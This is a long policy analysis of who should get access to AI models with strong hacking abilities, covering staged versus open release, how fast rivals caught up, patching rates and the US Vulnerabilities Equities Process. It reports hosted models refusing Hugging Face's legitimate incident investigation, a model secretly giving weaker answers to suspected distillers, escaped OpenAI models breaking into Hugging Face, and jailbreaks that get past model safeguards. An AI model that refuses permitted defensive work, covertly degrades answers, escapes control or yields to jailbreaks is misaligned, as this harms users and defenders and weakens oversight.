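Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He says defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can search it for flaws before release. In his view, a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation it wants, so it gains less from AI than defenders, who are currently losing. Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, whose owners watch for abuse, when they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If he is right, restrictions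 on hosted models mostly affect people who follow the rules.

His argument is more convincing for skilled attackers than for unskilled ones, who may never have been able to write an exploit before. He also notes that AI has been good at tricking people for a few years without transforming crime. This is somewhat reassuring, but he was writing in July, before the most capable open-weight hacking model came out.

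The July break-in by OpenAI's escaped models supports part of his case. The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. To investigate, it had to show an AI model the intruder's actual commands and exploit code. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the hosted models it tried first couldn't distinguish this from an attack and refused. Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The company completed the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, concluded that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security".

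That seems a fair description of this case. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, so the model could be just as useful to an intruder. A verified-access scheme could also, in principle, have approved Hugging Face's professional investigators in advance. The incident is a better argument for quick approval of security staff than for giving everyone an unfiltered model.

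### The June letter

On 14 June, two days after export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, a group of security specialists asked the government to lift the controls. SC Media reported that the group, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, addressed its letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The letter had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and more than 100 by 23 June.

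The signatories called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They also argued that the jailbreak that led to the directive allowed only secure code review, and that other leading models had the same weakness.

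The signatories know this work well, although several run security companies and had a commercial interest in getting the models back. If other models are nearly as good, which is the letter's main claim, withdrawing Mythos hardly slows attackers, but defenders can switch to those models too. The letter is most convincing on a narrower point, that officials shouldn't take away a useful defensive tool "without a good reason". Its argument applies much less to April, when Anthropic first held Mythos Preview back and no rival had publicly matched it.

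### The power of gatekeepers

Whoever decides who gets a model can use that power for other purposes. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises this concern about both companies and the government. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model secretly gave weaker answers to people suspected of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Users protested, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible. The government then imposed its export controls a few months after its public quarrel with Anthropic over military use. The paper argues that officials could use such measures for safety or to punish a company that won't cooperate, and that outsiders would struggle to tell which they were doing.

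It also argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from making systems more resilient. The evidence for this is weaker. Project Glasswing restricted a model and paid for repairs at the same time, so restricting access doesn't have to take money and attention away from repairs.

The worry about concentrated power and the needs of defenders lead to different policies. A hospital can search its code for flaws with an ordinary account, but the company that provides the model can still change it or close the account. Only publishing the weights lets users keep a model that no company or government can change or withdraw, and attackers can keep it too.

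### General release with safeguards

The mildest form of wide access is to sell a hosted model to anyone, with filters against misuse. Saxe wants this for frontier models, along with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. A small software firm could then check its code on launch day without applying for access.

How much the firm gains depends on how strict the model's filters are. Ferren writes that critics complained that Fable 5 refused all security questions. But filters loose enough to help the firm will also let through some requests from criminals. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) therefore favors a compromise that gives verified defenders more access than the public, but includes a much larger group than Glasswing did. One of its objections to a small closed group is that outsiders can't measure the results because the findings stay private.

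A company can reverse most of a general release by withdrawing the model or fixing a jailbreak, and it will probably need to. Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the company can't take back an exploit that a criminal has already written, or answers that a rival has used to train its own model.

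### Help for weaker defenders

A rural water utility may need someone who can run a model more than it needs permission to use one. Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams make this case in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. They expect open-source projects, small businesses and utilities to lag because these groups often lack money, urgency and technical expertise. Many utilities also run old industrial control systems that need custom repairs.

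The report recommends that Congress pay for finding and fixing flaws in these places, and that technology companies release some of their security tools as open source. A nonprofit could pool expertise and funding for open-source maintainers without taking away their independence. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google sells AI models, but most of the proposals would pay for repairs that are needed no matter who supplies the model.

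Ferren also wants the government to fund defenders, because he expects AI companies that go public to come under pressure to stop subsidising them. He thinks it should arrange tests of widely used open-source software and industrial control systems, and set benchmarks so that buyers can compare security tools.

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409, which contains the clause on rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, partly addresses this. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance. The Record reported that CISA's acting director promised partners "specific artificial intelligence access" within days.

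The order provides no new money for any of this, so a hospital could easily get access and have nobody to use it. The order does direct the White House budget office to look for existing grants, but these would go to applicants developing AI tools that detect flaws and wouldn't pay for an engineer at a water utility. CISA was already short of staff, and the Stimson Center notes that the administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by $700 million for 2027.

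After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus technical assistance. Staff used the credits to review code and test patches without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI has also begun a pilot to combine access with training, working with MS-ISAC, a network that shares threat information among state and local bodies.

In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for a global effort on cyber defence (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the companies ask governments to fund essential services that lack staff and to expand trusted-access schemes faster. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine wanted the companies to contribute substantial money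 of their own, and wanted the basics funded first, such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet. Starting with the basics is sensible for a utility whose pumps anyone can reach online, since an attacker may not need an undiscovered flaw to get in.

Subsidized access is the easiest of the three forms of wide access to undo, because the subsidy can end and the company can close the account. One lasting danger is a list of flaws that a utility has found but can't afford to fix.

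### Open weights

Published weights give defenders a model that nobody can take away. They can run it on their own machines, keep sensitive logs to themselves and adapt it to unusual systems. The Stimson Center adds that outside developers can look for problems that one company's staff would miss. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a free-market case for keeping both open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. Saxe wants American laboratories to publish more weights because he thinks abandoning the market for open models is risky.

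Publishing a model's weights is also the one form of access that a developer can't reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the risks this creates. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay didn't achieve much, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

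An attacker can use such a model to turn published security fixes into attacks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its code before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 those fixes, and it worked backwards to the flaws. For about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read a user's files once the user opened a web page. It did this against six recent Firefox releases.

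Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, offers the best evidence for wide access. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he saw little sign of serious new harm. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since an attacker still has to get victims to open the malicious page.

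The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the worst predictions. But it provides little evidence about the effects of a leak in April, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared.

### The reply from staged access

Most defenders run software that somebody else wrote. When the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, a hospital can install the patch without using the model that found it. Giving a model to a few dozen software makers first may therefore protect more hospitals than giving it to the hospitals. Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

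*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) set out the reasoning behind such schemes a year earlier, under the name "differential access". It accepts that adversaries can steal an advanced model, build their own or use an open one that is almost as capable. Staged access gives defenders only a temporary lead, and its value depends on how long that lead lasts and how quickly people install patches.

Wide access also does little for organisations that can't act on what a model finds. The Stimson Center itself says the people who patch software often can't keep up with the reports they already get. A clinic with no security staff would gain almost nothing from a general release, while a criminal could start using the model immediately.

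This reply is persuasive for widely used software and for the first months of a new capability. It is less persuasive for a utility's custom code or a badly configured network, which no launch partner will fix. The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, Ferren calls Glasswing "a strong start", and Kuntz and Williams support a 30-day government review. These critics mainly object to restrictions that last too long or that nobody has explained.

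### Who would hold control

| | General release with safeguards | Subsidised access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Developer | Developer | Developer, under a licence that lets others use the model |
| Custody | Developer | Developer | Anyone who downloads a copy |
| Release | Developer, with no list of approved customers | Developer and whoever pays the subsidy | Developer, once |
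| Use | Developer, through filters and monitoring | Developer, with fewer blocks for verified defenders | Each user |
| Oversight | Regulators and courts, through the developer | The same, plus the funder | Tests of the model, and prosecution of people who misuse it |

Once the weights are public, oversight of the model itself is mostly limited to testing it and warning people. Inspectors can still examine the developer, but an order to change the model won't affect copies already downloaded, so any binding check has to come before publication. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would still require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models.

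Once a model is published, governments can still prosecute people who misuse it. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But prosecutors usually act only after a break-in, and they can do little about an intruder whose own government protects him.

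## How far ahead the strongest models are, and for how long

The length of the strongest model's lead matters to most plans for controlling these models. If a rival catches up after three months, whoever controls the strongest model has a three-month head start on getting flaws fixed, and after that controls only one of several comparable models. A 30-day government review would use up a third of that lead before most defenders had access to the model. Negotiating a purchase of the model, or defending its seizure in court, could easily take a government longer than three months. If the lead lasted for years, its holder would have a near-monopoly on a weapon, and the case for taking the model out of private hands would be much stronger.

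People who disagree about the length of this head start are often measuring different things. A model may be ahead of what past progress would predict, ahead of its American competitors, or ahead of the best model that anyone can download. It may also be far better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws but only a little better at finding them.

### Tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic mainly compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code in web pages, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues tested how often each model could turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29.

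The researchers also ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third level and none above it. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

These differences are large, but Anthropic designed both tests and had a product to promote. The Firefox test also started from known flaws, so it measured only the ability to write exploits. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), this ability concerned the company most and was one of its main reasons for limiting the release.

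The best independent test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". Each model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Each model gets ten attempts.

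Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It did so in three attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also solved a simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had solved that simulation before, according to The Decoder.

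The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it was inside. The test does not show whether the model could attack a better-defended network, such as that of a bank whose security team keeps watch at night.

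### Exploiting flaws and finding them

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the usual pace of improvement, a model this good would have appeared around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

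On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Many people thought GPT-5.5 had already caught up, and AISI's results on 30 April gave them good reason. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack twice in ten attempts and outscored Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, by 71.4 percent to 68.6. But Epoch AI points out that some of the early comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Project Glasswing's members received. Scores on several of the older benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so those benchmarks couldn't show how far apart two strong models were.

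In *How good is Mythos?*, the blogger pointestimate disagrees with Epoch AI and thinks Mythos Preview was roughly on trend. The main evidence is CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a known flaw and writes code that triggers a crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. The disagreement depends on whether CyberGym scores can still rise much. The blogger thinks they can, while Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions and vague descriptions put a perfect score out of reach. Epoch AI has the better case because it also uses tests on which no model is near the maximum score.

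The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, partly because no good benchmark exists. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 organisations and found that the number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for Glasswing's members to use the model, so people may have found more flaws because they were searching more.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview. The model reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model searched any better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier, according to Anthropic.

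Epoch AI concludes that Mythos raises fewer false alarms than other models and judges better which flaws are serious, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time. The security specialist Bruce Schneier goes further than the evidence allows when he writes, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the model's supposed superiority at finding flaws is "just not true".

If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic's restrictions hinder attackers more than defenders. A hospital outside Glasswing could still do much of its search for software flaws with a model already on sale, but a criminal who wanted finished exploits had no equally good substitute in April.

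### The test on classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. On 23 June, a US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified flaws in classified systems but had not necessarily exploited them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

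If the model only identified flaws, the agencies got a list of things to fix, much as Mozilla did. If it broke in, a foreign spy with a similar model and a way onto the network might be able to do the same. Neither account says what access the testers gave the model at the start or whether anyone was defending the systems. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so the model may well have started with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain.

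Even Warner's version gives little information about the head start, because nobody has said publicly how another model or a team of human experts did on the same systems.

### The software around a model

A model's score also depends on the software that selects what it examines, runs its code and checks its answers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. The researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. They built a pipeline in which several copies of the model read the code while conventional tools searched for known dangerous patterns, fed the program prepared inputs and detected memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

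The researchers then removed the handcrafted parts, including the pattern search and the prepared inputs. Without them, the same model could not produce an input that crashed the program for any of the nine flaws, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

This is good evidence that when a model and other software are scored together, the model can get credit for work the other software did. It doesn't show that a laptop model with the right pipeline can replace Mythos Preview. The researchers had refined the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, and real programs are far larger than the test code. They also didn't try a bigger model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the pipeline a stronger model could do without.

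Supporters of restrictions can even cite the small model's score of zero without the pipeline, because an attacker who couldn't build the pipeline would have got nothing from the model. Riegler and colleagues reply that spy agencies and organised criminals have the expertise to build one, and that a pipeline becomes easy to use once somebody publishes it.

A project called AgentFlow automatically searches for better software to put around a model. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. The search took seven days on 192 advanced chips. A group with that much computing power can therefore narrow the gap with the strongest models without training a new one. Tests that use simple surrounding software may also underestimate what attackers can already do.

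### How soon others caught up

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and the model reached its first customers 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by the summer, four closed models on public sale had finished AISI's 32-step attack, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. The head start among American companies therefore lasted between a few weeks and three months.

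Open-weight models took longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared each open model with the closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The last row of the table comes from a later AISI test.

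| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Three newer simulated networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

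CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't adapt its test software to get the most out of them. A full attempt at the simulated network also cost less with the open models, at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

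None of these open models had matched the jump in April, and AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't be used to predict when one would. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released that month, finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It did worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, the best models were able to run arbitrary code using about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any.

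The security firm Irregular found the same pattern on its benchmark of long attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some of the tasks a few months after closed models first did, but that closed models still had a clear lead on the hardest ones. Irregular thinks unreliability over long operations limited Kimi K3 more than gaps in its security knowledge did.

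Three months later, Moonshot had closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that the company's new model matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks with stronger protections, such as real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, that difference is too small to show that either model is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

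Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

In May, Anthropic predicted that many companies would "soon" have models as capable as Mythos Preview. A more specific forecast gave them 6 to 18 months. American companies took less than six months, and open-weight models took about six. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so a model that matches Mythos 5 is roughly at the level Mythos Preview reached in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six months after Mythos Preview, and its weights followed in the seventh month.

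This comparison covers attacks on networks. The strongest models' lead in writing exploits might have lasted longer, but GLM-5.3 was already building working attacks on Firefox by the autumn. The upper end of the forecast now looks much too long.

Release dates also understate the leader's advantage, since companies use their models internally first. By December, Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5, and AISI judged that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" since July. A company that keeps improving its models can therefore give defenders a head start of several months with each new model. That is long enough for staged access to be useful, but it won't keep others from getting any particular capability for long.

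### How many flaws get fixed

Large companies used their head start to repair software quickly. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing member, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that such companies may have needed only a few weeks, because they can patch their own code.

Open-source projects have been much slower. Anthropic has used its models to search them for flaws since before April and publishes running totals. The figures for 22 May come from Anthropic's first progress report and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a security mailing list post that gave the early totals. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

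| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and fewer than 2 percent of everything its models had flagged. The second figure overstates the problem because the flagged total includes unchecked crashes and suspected flaws. Still, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flagged findings and confirmed 94 percent as real.

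The main bottleneck in fixing flaws is human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a patch. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Outsiders have questioned the totals. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public list of individual flaws about five months into the project. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the list showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check his comparison against the public list.

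In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The number of patches is the most useful of these figures, but it counts the fixes that maintainers have released, not how many users have installed them.

### A short and a long head start

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the reported flaws, or about 100 a month. Judging by Garrity's figure from the middle of that period, the pace hardly changed.

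Suppose maintainers receive reports of 5,000 flaws on the day a new model appears and none after that. The number they fix before rivals catch up is the number they fix per month multiplied by the length of the head start in months. The table uses head starts of four months, the low end of AISI's July estimate, and 18 months, the high end of the forecast.

| Patches a month | Fixed in 4 months | Fixed in 18 months |
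|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 (8 percent) | 1,800 (36 percent) |
| 200 | 800 (16 percent) | 3,600 (72 percent) |

At the recent pace of fixes, 3,200 flaws would still be open when rivals catch up, even with the long head start, and fixing all 5,000 would take more than four years. Doubling the pace would fix as many flaws before rivals catch up as doubling the head start would. A faster pace is also probably easier for a government to arrange, since Congress can pay for engineers to help open-source maintainers but can't decide when a Chinese company publishes its next model.

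The example is too pessimistic in some ways, because maintainers can fix the most dangerous flaws first, companies that own their code work much faster, and an attacker with a similar model won't find all the same flaws. In other ways it is too optimistic. Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by more than 600 a month over the same period, about six times as fast as maintainers patched them. The example also assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it, but an intelligence agency may have reasons not to.

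## What governments do with the flaws the models find

A government that finds a flaw in a popular program can tell the maker, who repairs it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's computers. Friends and enemies run the same software, so the government has to choose between helping to secure both sides' networks and leaving both vulnerable. Bruce Schneier made this point years before Mythos in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, on his blog Schneier on Security, and he has long argued that defence matters more.

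The US departments of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security are more likely to want to tell a software maker about a flaw, while the Defense Department and the spy agencies are more likely to want to keep it secret, according to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government*. The NSA has both interests because it breaks into foreign networks and protects classified American ones. In *After the Flood*, the former White House officials Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) write that even the NSA's hackers have wanted to tell the maker about some flaws they thought were too dangerous to keep secret.

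Governments face this choice much more often because of AI models. An AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and for most of 2025 the reported finds numbered in single or double digits, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

### American agencies and Mythos

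Most public information about the government's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April, two of them said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA, the civilian defence agency, did not have the model. Other organisations with access were mostly using it to look for exploitable flaws in their own networks.

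In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations", with about six Anthropic engineers inside the agency to help it use and customise the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper cited people familiar with the arrangement, who expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations.

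The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved a contract for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. This was partly because the spy agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips. The contract, which the two sides were still finalising, would bar the model from processing Americans' data. It reportedly left out the phrase "any lawful use", which had derailed Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

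The clause on Americans' data protects against surveillance. It probably wouldn't stop the NSA from keeping secret a flaw in a program that millions of Americans use, because a mistake in code isn't data about anyone. A criminal could later find the same flaw and use it to break into a clinic in Ohio.

Parts of the NSA then lost Mythos 5 because of the June export controls. One unnamed source told DiMolfetta that some analysts learned on Friday 19 June that their access would end. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The defence editor of The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA's red teams had lost access because they got it through Project Glasswing. Red teams attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. If the official was right, the restrictions hurt some of the agency's defensive work,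 but it is unclear whether they hurt its offensive work as much.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, two months after the launch, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same complaint from technology chiefs at other agencies. By early July, CISA was using Mythos to search the government's own code for flaws that foreign spies or criminals could use, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as reported in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026).

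For about two months, the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, had the model and CISA, the main civilian defender, did not. CISA was short of staff and may simply have been slow, so this doesn't prove that the administration cared more about attack. It still mattered that the NSA had the model first, because CISA can't press for the repair of a flaw that only the NSA knows about.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

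The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the flaw. The government set up the process in 2010 but did not disclose it until 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report and revealed the process to support its denial.

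A review goes through five steps, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends reporting it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. The agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their own work, whether offensive or defensive.
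4. If they can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy.
5. If the board votes to report the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If the board votes to keep it, members look at it again every year. They have one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or another state are exploiting it.

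The board also has intermediate options. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain.

Under a revised charter from 2017, the board must put the public's interest and the security of critical systems first, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. To apply this test, members have to estimate how much damage the flaw could do at home. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for this. Even Microsoft struggled to find out who had built its code into medical devices or bank machines. Only government agencies sit on the board, an arrangement that civil liberties groups criticised when the first charter became public.

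Flaws are exempt from review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares them under a memorandum of understanding. The agency only has to tell the board's chair about them and give the other members a count. The exemption for purchased flaws is hard to defend on security grounds. A seller wants a non-disclosure agreement when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers, so other buyers may already have some of the exempt flaws.

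The government has said that it reports more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. When Zero Day wrote in early 2025, the only published figures were on a single page, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government reported 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had kept in earlier years. If it reported more than 90 percent that year, the board reviewed at most 43 flaws and kept at most four. The page doesn't give either number, and the calculation leaves out the exempt flaws. In 2016, Healey and his students estimated that the entire US stock of zero-days was in the dozens, he wrote in The Christian Science Monitor. Many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands.

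A procedure designed for dozens of flaws will struggle to handle as many as a model like Mythos can find. Six weeks after Project Glasswing began, reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 serious flaws in open-source projects, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. If the NSA found only a tenth as many, it would send the board 150 cases, almost four times the number the government reported in fiscal 2023. Healey and Daniel think the process must change because AI is finding so many flaws. One obvious change would be for agencies to report every flaw automatically unless one of them asks for a review.

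### Flaws found with a company's model

The VEP covers non-exempt flaws that US agencies and their contractors find or that foreign partners share. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find a flaw, the natural reading is that the agency found it, as with any other tool. An Anthropic engineer working inside the agency would probably count as a contractor. On this reading, any such flaw either of them finds should go to the board.

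If the supply contract made a model's output confidential, an agency's lawyers might argue that the exemption for non-disclosure agreements covers the flaws it finds, even though paying for a model isn't the same as buying a flaw. The reported terms of the NSA contract include no such clause. No court or inspector general has publicly ruled on the question, and neither has the review board.

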